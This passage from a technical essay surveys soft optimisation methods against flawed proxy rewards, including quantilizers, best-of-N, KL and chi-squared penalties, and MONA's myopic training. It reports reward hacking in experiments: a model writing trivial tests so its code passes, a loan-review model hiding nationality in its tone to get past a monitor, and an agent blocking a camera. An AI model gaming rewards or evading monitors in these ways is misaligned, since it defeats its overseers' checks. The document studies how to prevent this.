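| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15 | 1.04 |

At 100 steps, the step-level quantilizer's q is 0.979, so at each step it can do little more than avoid the worst 2 per cent of actions. The plan-level quantilizer does better but achieves only about a tenth of the maximiser's gain. Relaxing the limit isn't a practical fix for either, because averaging 0.9 per step over 100 steps would require a multiplier of more than 10⁵⁷ for the plan-level quantilizer and about 10⁷⁰ for the step-level one.

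Knowing how the harm depends on the steps helps far more. If the total hidden cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m steps, and the steps don't affect one another, then no term can grow by more than a factor of (1/q)^m. A step-level quantilizer can therefore use q = 8^(−1/m).

| Most steps that can combine to cause harm | q at each step | Gain over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 0.125 | 44 |
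| 2 | 0.35 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

If designers could show that no harm involves more than three steps, they would therefore recover half of the maximiser's gain. But in the share-trading example, the harm involves a million steps.

In the toy case, all steps also matter equally, whereas a real plan may depend on one or two decisions, and designers could then use most of the allowance on those. The toy case assumes too that the base distribution chooses well or badly at each step independently, but a skilled courier tends to do well throughout. If each sampled plan came from a courier who scored the same number at every step, with that number uniform between 0 and 1, the plan-level quantilizer would gain 44 over 100 steps, because picking a good plan would mean picking a good courier. So the result depends heavily on whether the base distribution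 contains plans that are good from start to finish.

### Why not sample whole plans?

The main obstacle is computation. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the base distribution gets each one right half the time, and a single mistake makes the whole plan fail. An agent that samples whole plans needs about a million attempts to find one that works, while an agent that can recognise each correct step needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 in all. Both end up with the same plans and make them about a million times as likely as under the base distribution, so working step by step saves computation but doesn't make the result any safer.

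Scoring a plan also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to predict everything that follows from it. In an uncertain world, the agent must sample policies and estimate each one's expected utility over many possible futures. It must also stick to the policy it sampled, because sampling again midway would introduce another factor of 1/q.

One suggested shortcut is to train the agent against a second system that bets on whether a plan came from the agent or from the base distribution. At suitable odds, the second system makes money only if the agent makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. This would avoid drawing huge numbers of plans, but it would protect only against differences that the second system can learn to detect.

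An agent can also randomise over destinations. The quantilising agent that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues designed for corrupted rewards chooses at random among states with a high observed reward. If an agent makes that choice once and then travels to the chosen state, its chance of ending up in a corrupt state doesn't grow with the length of the journey. The guarantee covers only the destination, so an ordinary planner could still pick a harmful route.

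### Planning less far ahead

A shorter horizon limits an agent in a different way, because the agent still maximises but ignores what happens later. It therefore misses good plans whose benefits come late. But Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent can get better results over the full horizon by planning over a shorter one, because its model of the world is never perfect.

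They separate the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one the planner uses, γ. The planner estimates transition probabilities from data and uses γ to find the best policy for that estimated world. The rewards it then earns in the real world are discounted by γ_eval. With γ = 0, the best policy is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties), whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, the set of policies that are optimal for some transition probabilities grows and never loses a member. With ten states and two actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. A larger set gives the planner more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data. This is the optimizer's curse again, and in machine learning it is called overfitting.

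Their bound on the loss shows both effects. Write H = 1/(1 − γ_eval) and h = 1/(1 − γ) for the two effective horizons, in steps, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the truly optimal policy is at most

(H − h) + 2h² × √[ ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state. The first term falls as the planner looks further ahead, and the second rises. More data shrinks the second term, so the best h grows with n.

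The bound shows how the best h changes with the amount of data, but it is too loose to be a useful estimate of the loss. With ten states, two actions, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, a thousand observations of every action put the best h at about 3 steps, but the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 98.5 out of a possible 100. With 100,000 observations, the best h is about 30 steps and the guaranteed maximum loss is still 85.

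The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but its average never rose above about 0.65. They found the same pattern in a rock-collecting task where the planner had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

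Learned models still show this pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of a trained agent on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation as at the agent's usual setting, and performance fell by 9 to 86 per cent on three of the tasks.

Good short-range predictions don't guarantee good long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on one task, and the one that predicted single steps best was the worst for long-range planning. Its sharper predictions may have led the optimiser to commit to near-maximal actions. But the versions also differed in how much history they used, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

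When the model is accurate, the only reason to plan over a shorter horizon is to save computation. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study this situation in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* and identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss in performance from planning less far ahead.

None of this directly addresses a wrong utility function. A planner can detect errors in its model by testing the model on held-back data, and Jiang and colleagues found that choosing γ this way came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data. This test can't reveal a flaw in the proxy utility, because the planner scores the held-back data with the same proxy.

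### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A short horizon can still help with a flawed proxy if the flaw takes several steps to exploit. The difficulty is to keep the agent useful. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that tries to do both. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, but they add an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

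r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. An ordinary agent would add the rewards it expects to collect itself.

Suppose the delivery robot uses the flawed proxy and the neighbour's offer is worth 6.5. An ordinary planner values driving out at 7.64, so it drives out and takes the alley. An overseer who expects a sensible courier to take the main road gives driving out an approval of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The MONA robot therefore values driving out at 6.2, which is less than 6.5, and goes to the neighbour, even though nobody has noticed the flaw in the alley's score.

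If the neighbour's offer is worth only 5, the MONA robot drives out. Once on the street, it can exploit the flaw in a single step, so it takes the alley unless the overseer disapproves. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. MONA removes the incentive only for reward hacking that takes several steps. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

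The MONA paper compares its method in three environments with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

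In the second environment, the same kind of model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, with a monitor penalising any mention of it, and then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. Changing the nationality on applications greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's, which was about as high as it could be without that information.

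The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, but an agent that first pushed a block in front of the camera could collect the reward twice. Planners with a long horizon blocked the camera, and the MONA planner did not. With noise added to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

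The researchers built these environments so that cheating would take more than one step, so they test the mechanism well but are poor evidence of how often it would matter. They also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. Results from another environment, where two agents could collude in auctions, were inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion either.

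### Where the foresight comes from

MONA's performance depends on the overseer's approval. If the approval equals the value an expert would go on to achieve, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert on the same reward. If it equals the value of the optimal continuation, the agent is optimal. But if the overseer is too pessimistic, the agent passes up good plans. For example, an overseer who thought the street was worth 6 would send the delivery robot to the neighbour for 5, when driving out could have earned 6.2.

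The agent also can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. Because of this limitation, they don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking.

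The problem returns if an overseer tries to improve the approval by checking how things turn out. In the loan environment, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The trained model then learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. If the overseer carried out every plan and approved actions according to the results, MONA would be the same as ordinary training. The approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance.

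Adjusting the planning horizon isn't a reliable way to control safety either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first steps of a harmful plan if those steps happen to bring high rewards on their own. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is much less dangerous than deliberately searching for such a plan, which seems right, but they can't prove it.

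### Language models that choose one step at a time

An agent that considers only its next step does badly when nothing else supplies foresight. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents that reason one step at a time behave like short-sighted planners. They tested this on questions whose answers lie several links away in a database of facts. Every question had a valid path to its answer, and the result of following each link was known, so failures came from how the agent chose links.

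The researchers also built traps, which are links that look best at first but lead nowhere useful. The methods all performed equally well when agents were forced to begin with a correct link, and all failed when agents were forced into a trap. The researchers compared step-by-step choice, a short lookahead, and beam search, which keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by step scores. Their own method, FLARE, simulates possible paths three steps ahead and uses the outcomes to revise the value of the first step. It then takes that step and plans again.

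| Method | Falls into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovers after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Keeping more paths open made the agents more likely to begin with a trap, because they still ranked the paths without considering later steps. Looking ahead also made up for a smaller model. On the hardest set of questions, with the same agent framework, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE answered 58.1 per cent correctly, while the much stronger GPT-4o, choosing step by step, answered 58.2 per cent correctly.

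In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through text commands, FLARE raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3 to 77.8 per cent. In the same study, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4 per cent without a separate planner, which weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that agents need explicit lookahead. The foresight can evidently come from training, and newer models than those tested may rely more on training for it.

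Long tasks are still difficult for more recent models. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 variants and Claude models at web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure. Small error rates also compound. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time.

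These findings don't refute MONA. Wang and colleagues prove that step-by-step choice can be arbitrarily bad, but their proof allows step scores that contain no information about the future, which MONA's approval is meant to provide. The findings do show how much depends on the overseer's judgement. The obvious repair carries the risk that MONA was designed to avoid. FLARE uses a language model to score simulated paths, so if that model overrates a harmful three-step plan, FLARE is well suited to finding it. Such a plan has little chance to appear in tests that use questions with known answers.

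Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent optimises real rewards over the next M steps and relies on approval beyond that. This reduces the burden on the overseer, who no longer has to foresee the immediate consequences of each action. It is safe only if the shortest harmful plan that would increase the agent's reward takes longer than M steps, and designers would have to judge that without knowing what the plan is.

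## What have experiments with trained systems found?

Most guarantees for soft rules assume that the agent can sample exactly from its base distribution. A trained system learns only an approximation of that distribution from examples, and it often learns its proxy utility the same way. Experiments can show how much protection remains under these conditions.

### Imitating the best demonstrations

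In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards without falling, and the proxy rewarded a forward lean at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

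Carey used the proxy to rank complete games played by people, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He did five training runs for each value of q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01).

| Game | Demonstrations | What the maximiser learned | Quantilizers' true reward compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | to stay on the right-hand hill | somewhat worse |
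| Hopper | 3,835 | to lean forwards and fall over | much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | to trap the ball | somewhat worse |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. People who leaned further forward in that game also tended to hop better, so forward lean was a useful way to choose among human games, even though maximising it worked very badly.

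Video Pinball was the only game for which Carey's theorems give a quantilizer a useful guarantee, because its proxy could overstate the true reward but not understate it. The quantilizers may have done poorly there partly because they had little to learn from. The top 1 per cent of the demonstrations is about 38 games in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

The trained agents were also not exact quantilizers. In Hopper, the agent moved each joint by the average of the network's predictions instead of sampling a movement. An average of two human movements may be one that no human makes, so the quantilizer's bound wouldn't apply even if the network were perfect. Every demonstration was a complete game, so people had already shown the agents good plans from start to finish. We therefore can't tell from the study how well a quantilizer would handle a long task without such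 recordings.

### Best-of-N sampling

Developers of language models often use best-of-N, a simpler rule that comes close to quantilizing. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), this method is widely used in training the most capable models.

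Best-of-N gives the same protection as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, because an answer with probability p on a single draw has at most an N × p chance of appearing among N draws.

It selects a little less efficiently than that quantilizer and moves less far from the base model, with a KL divergence of

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or 1.4 for N = 10, compared with 2.3 for the quantilizer.

Best-of-N, like quantilizing, gives weaker protection if an agent applies it again at every step of a long task. Most experiments apply it only once per prompt, to choose a single answer, so they test it where its guarantee is strongest.

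### The over-optimisation curve

The scoring model is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Measuring what happens when a system optimises strongly for its scores would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its "gold" scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences.

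As the system selected harder, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-N: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is not the sharpness of a softmax rule. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

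The formulas imply very different margins for error for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 150 answers, a system would have to draw about 26 million to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero when d is 2.7 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues observed that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d proportional to the number of steps. So if the curve held that far, a training run 2.7 times as long as the ideal one would produce a model no better than the original.

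Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N. It also used far more KL divergence to get there, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The KL penalty, which developers add to the reward to keep a model near its starting point, produced the most awkward result for soft rules. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model that had moved a given distance from its starting point got the same gold score with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

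The same curve appears in some newer methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the true reward. Smaller models, and models allowed to diverge less from the starting model, relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

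In all these experiments, another model assigns the "true" reward. If that model makes some of the same errors as the proxy, the experiment will miss them and underestimate the damage.

### How much selection the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand harder selection. Gao and colleagues found that it does, but couldn't describe the relationship neatly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a relationship from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

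Suppose the designers allow a KL divergence of at most K. A standard inequality about relative entropy then limits the average gain in true reward to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals

σ × √(2K).

For the best of 1,000 answers, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. Selecting with perfect scores would achieve 3.24 standard deviations, so the limit is close to what is possible.

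The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the agent has no information about the rest. If only a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however strongly the agent selects. The designers should therefore let K grow in line with ln(pM). For best-of-N, ten times as much data justifies drawing roughly ten times as many answers.

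Gains from more data are slow. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling the initial value would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest gold reward achieved, and one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so these results barely distinguish the two. With noisy preferences, log M fitted very slightly better. For the larger proxies, trained on noiseless preferences, √(log M) had a clearer advantage. The results were similar for best-of-N and for a softmax rule.

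The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which designers of a real system can't do. The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls after the peak. Its proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Selecting too hard with such a proxy would waste effort but do no harm, as with scores statistically corrected for the optimizer's curse. The decline must therefore come from ways a trained reward model falls short of that ideal.

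Aouad and colleagues tested only the choice of a single answer, and results may be worse on longer tasks. They cite a related model by Marklund and colleagues (2026), in which an agent's pursuit of an imperfect goal over a large space of outcomes very probably ends in catastrophe.

### Why the true reward falls

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an increase of 1 in the proxy score then raises the expected true reward by

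Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

This is always positive, so selecting harder always brings further gains, though smaller ones than the proxy indicates. The gains can reverse only if errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, constructs a small example in which a language model gives one of three answers. The reward depends partly on whether the answer is acceptable and partly on a feature unrelated to quality.

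| Answer | Chance under the base model | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploits the flaw | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the base model's answers, higher reward is associated with higher acceptability, so the reward would look useful in a routine check. But the answer with the highest reward is the least acceptable. Gans considers a model trained to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, which gives a softmax rule whose sharpness is 1 divided by the penalty's weight. As the weight goes to zero, acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4. Applying both softmax and best-of-N to the same three answers shows how acceptability changes between these extremes.

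| Rule | Chance of the flawed answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 0.74 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| Penalty weight 0.035 | 7% | 0.86 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| Penalty weight 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Best of 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| Best of 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

An example with only three answers reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Moderate selection mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and harder selection replaces good answers with the flawed one. The example shows that this can happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does. Training makes this model worse than it was at the start only once the penalty weight falls to about 0.008.

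Gans argues for applying preferences when selecting among a model's answers, rather than when training the model. Training a model towards one objective makes it less useful if the objective later changes, because the model rarely produces answers that score well on the new one. Selecting from the answers of a base model without this training keeps those answers available, and designers can reduce N at any time. However, Gans's proof compares hard training with an ideal selector that scores every answer correctly by the new objective, which a selector using a flawed proxy cannot do. Selection also requires extra computation for every answer, whereas training requires it only once.

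### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if very large errors aren't rare enough. Suppose the proxy overstates an answer's true reward by more than t with probability 1/t³, and the error is unrelated to the true reward. A policy could follow the base model most of the time and, with a small probability ε, give an answer whose error exceeds t. Its KL divergence is then at most

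ε × ln(t³) = 3ε × ln t,

while its expected proxy reward rises by about 1.5 × εt. If ε = 1/√t, increasing t sends the divergence towards zero and the proxy reward towards infinity.

| Error exceeded, t | Chance of giving such an answer, ε | KL divergence, at most | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.28 | 150 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.041 | 1,500 | 0 |
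| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0055 | 15,000 | 0 |

No matter how heavily the penalty is weighted, the agent can keep gaining proxy reward while barely departing from the base model and achieving nothing of value. This strategy fails if the errors are normally distributed, because the tails are thin enough that the divergence needed to reach a larger error grows faster than the error.

In practice, best-of-N is much less exposed to extreme reward errors than reinforcement learning is. Under the base model, an error above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so the system would have to draw about 10¹⁸ answers to find one. Reinforcement learning can reach such an answer gradually, through a series of small changes to the model that raise the score. Real reward models also have a maximum score, so what matters is whether their errors look heavy-tailed across the range that training can reach. Experiments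 with a few thousand draws provide little evidence about such rare errors.

Gao and colleagues argue that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A long task offers many places for such a change.

### Penalising rare answers more heavily

The KL divergence takes the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each answer, so it treats enormous increases leniently. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. Define a policy's coverage cost as

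C(π) = Σ π(a) × π(a) / p(a).

C is the average, over the answers the policy gives, of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the base distribution. The chi-squared divergence of the policy from the base distribution is C − 1. The base distribution itself has C = 1, and a q-quantilizer has C = 1/q.

This measure limits the damage from errors when designers know their mean square under the base distribution, which Huang and colleagues write as ε². (This ε is unrelated to the small probability in the previous example.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy overstates the policy's expected true reward by at most

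√(C × ε²).

In the heavy-tailed example the errors have finite variance, so limiting C also limits how much the agent can gain from them. Huang and colleagues prove that the dependence on C and ε is unavoidable. For any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a case where the method falls short of a policy with coverage cost at most C by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²).

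The corresponding soft rule is easy to derive. An agent that maximises expected proxy reward minus (η/2) × C(π) chooses

π(a) = p(a) × max(0, U(a) − λ) / η,

where U is the proxy score, η sets the strength of the penalty and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Below the cut-off, the agent never chooses an answer. Above it, an answer's relative probability grows in a straight line with its score, whereas a quantilizer would apply the same factor to every answer and softmax an exponentially growing one.

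In the earlier example of a million plans, one of them flawed, the chi-squared rule with η = 2 raises the average value of the ordinary plans it picks from 5 to 7.9. It picks the flawed plan about once in 2,000 attempts, which lowers its expected true utility to 2.9. Softmax's expected true utility is already −200 when the ordinary plans it picks average only 5.08. The 0.01-quantilizer does far better than both, with an expected true utility of 8.95, because its choices don't depend on how high the flawed plan scores.

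Limiting chi-squared divergence also gives intermediate protection against a rare disaster. A policy with the same chi-squared divergence as a 0.2-quantilizer could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to 0.2 per cent. A policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer could raise it to 15 per cent, while the quantilizer itself could raise it only to five in a million.

Huang and colleagues applied chi-squared regularisation without retraining the language model. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws answers from the model and uses a reward model's scores to decide which ones to reject. They compared it with best-of-N on several tasks, including the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using the imperfect reward model OASST. As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell, even though its reward model scores kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism,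 the scores levelled off and accuracy didn't fall.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can also be optimal with a well-chosen N, if the base model gives every answer of the comparison policy a reasonable probability. With the pessimistic method, drawing too many answers does no harm, but the designers still have to choose the strength of the penalty. The theory also requires the mean square error, which a sample of ordinary answers will underestimate if it misses the rare ones. In the million-plan example, the root-mean-square error is 11, but a sample without the flawed plan would give an estimate of zero.

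Designers could instead keep best-of-N and tune how hard it selects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect proxy must eventually reduce the true reward. It introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best setting, and Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N that comes very close to a softmax rule when rewards are uniformly distributed. In its experiments, tuned selection significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-N with little extra computation. Tuning needs some information about the true reward, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true reward peaks. Designers can get that information on a short mathematics problem by checking the answer, but on a task that lasts for months they might have to wait for the outcome, and a setting tuned on short tasks might be wrong for it.

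### Planning on a pessimistic estimate

A pessimistic planner still maximises, but it uses a cautious estimate of value, such as a lower bound. Suppose a robot has several value estimates for each route. They average 8 for the main road, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 9.6 for the alley, with a standard deviation of 2. If the robot subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the main road scores 7.8 and the alley 7.6, so it takes the main road.

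This works only if the estimates differ where they are wrong. The designers who forgot about the fire exit would have given every estimator the same flawed score for a jam, so the estimates would match and the robot would confidently take the alley.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests a version that also uses disagreement among human judges. The agent trains five value estimators and picks the action with the highest value of

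μ / (1 + λ × (ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average estimate, σₘ is the disagreement among the estimators and σₕ is the disagreement among the judges. The constants λ, α and β set how much each kind of disagreement matters, and in the experiments they were 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

Dividing by the uncertainty makes actions with negative estimated values look less bad. If blocking the fire exit has an estimated value of −40 and the disagreements add up to 3, the formula returns −10, whereas subtracting the uncertainty would give −43. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score covers only positive values.

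In the smallest test, the agent crossed a 6 × 6 grid to reach a goal worth 10, passing a trap that appeared to be worth 4. The next table shows the average number of visits to the trap over ten training runs.

| Agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but ignores them when choosing | 13.5 |
| Discounts for disagreement among judges only | 9 |
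| Discounts for disagreement among estimators only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

In Singha's experiment, measuring uncertainty helped little unless the agent acted on it. But the judges were simulated, and Singha made one of them five times as noisy on traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement showed where the traps were. Disagreement among real judges would show this only if they noticed that something was odd.

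The reported numbers also raise doubts. The discounting agent had a true return of −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching anything would also get −4.0, because each step subtracts 0.1. Singha puts the gap between observed and true return at 3.2, but the figures given, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. For a 10 × 10 grid, Singha reports 10 trap visits against 141 in one comparison and 274 against about 4,290 in another.

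Singha also ran the method on two simulated walking robots. On one, ordinary agents reached returns of around 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, about the level of a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator. If that is right, the discounting agent gave up about two thirds of the proxy return to keep a normal gait.

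In the grid, the agent receives the trap's reward as soon as it steps on the trap, and even the largest version of the task lasts only 80 steps. An agent on a longer task could combine many actions that all its estimators and judges rate with high confidence into a plan that none of them has evaluated.

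## Which axioms of rational choice do these rules break?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern preferences between lotteries, but a soft rule only gives the probability of each choice. One can either infer a ranking from the agent's choices and check it against the axioms, or write axioms for the choice probabilities. Psychologists and economists have taken the second approach since the 1950s, because people often choose differently when they face the same options twice.

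### Axioms for random choice

The best-known of these is the choice axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1957. Write P(a, A) for the probability that an agent picks option a from a menu A. For any smaller menu B that contains a, the axiom requires

P(a, A) = P(a, B) × P(B, A),

where P(B, A) is the probability that the agent's pick from A lies in B. The odds between two options then can't depend on what else is on the menu. If the delivery robot takes the main road four times as often as the alley when it has only those two plans, it must keep the same ratio when it can also leave the parcel with the neighbour.

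Luce later called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) makes the claim precise. It proves that an agent obeys the axiom if and only if its behaviour could come from first finding the best options on the menu, according to a complete and transitive preference, and then breaking ties among them at random with fixed relative weights. Any option the agent sometimes takes therefore counts as one of the best, and it must still count as one on any smaller menu that includes it.

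The choice axiom doesn't mention lotteries. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer bring them in with *Random Expected Utility* (2006), which models an agent that draws a utility function at random and then maximises its expected value. A random choice rule fits this model if and only if it meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: adding a lottery to the menu never makes the agent more likely to choose one that was already there.
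- Linearity: mixing every lottery on the menu with the same further lottery leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is the independence axiom for random choice.
- Extremeness: the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu.
- Mixture continuity: the choice probabilities vary continuously as the proportions of a mixture change.

An agent that meets all four may look erratic, but it maximises some utility function every time it chooses.

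### Quantilizers depend on the menu

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 1/2 has three options, A, B and C, in descending order of expected proxy utility, and the base distribution gives each a probability of 1/3. It takes A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time, and never takes C. If C is removed, so that A and B each have a base probability of 1/2, the quantilizer takes A every time.

Removing C, an option the agent never takes, makes it stop taking B. This violates Luce's axiom. Adding C back raises the chance that the agent takes B from zero to one third, which violates monotonicity. No utility function over A, B and C can explain this behaviour, even if the agent draws a new function for each choice.

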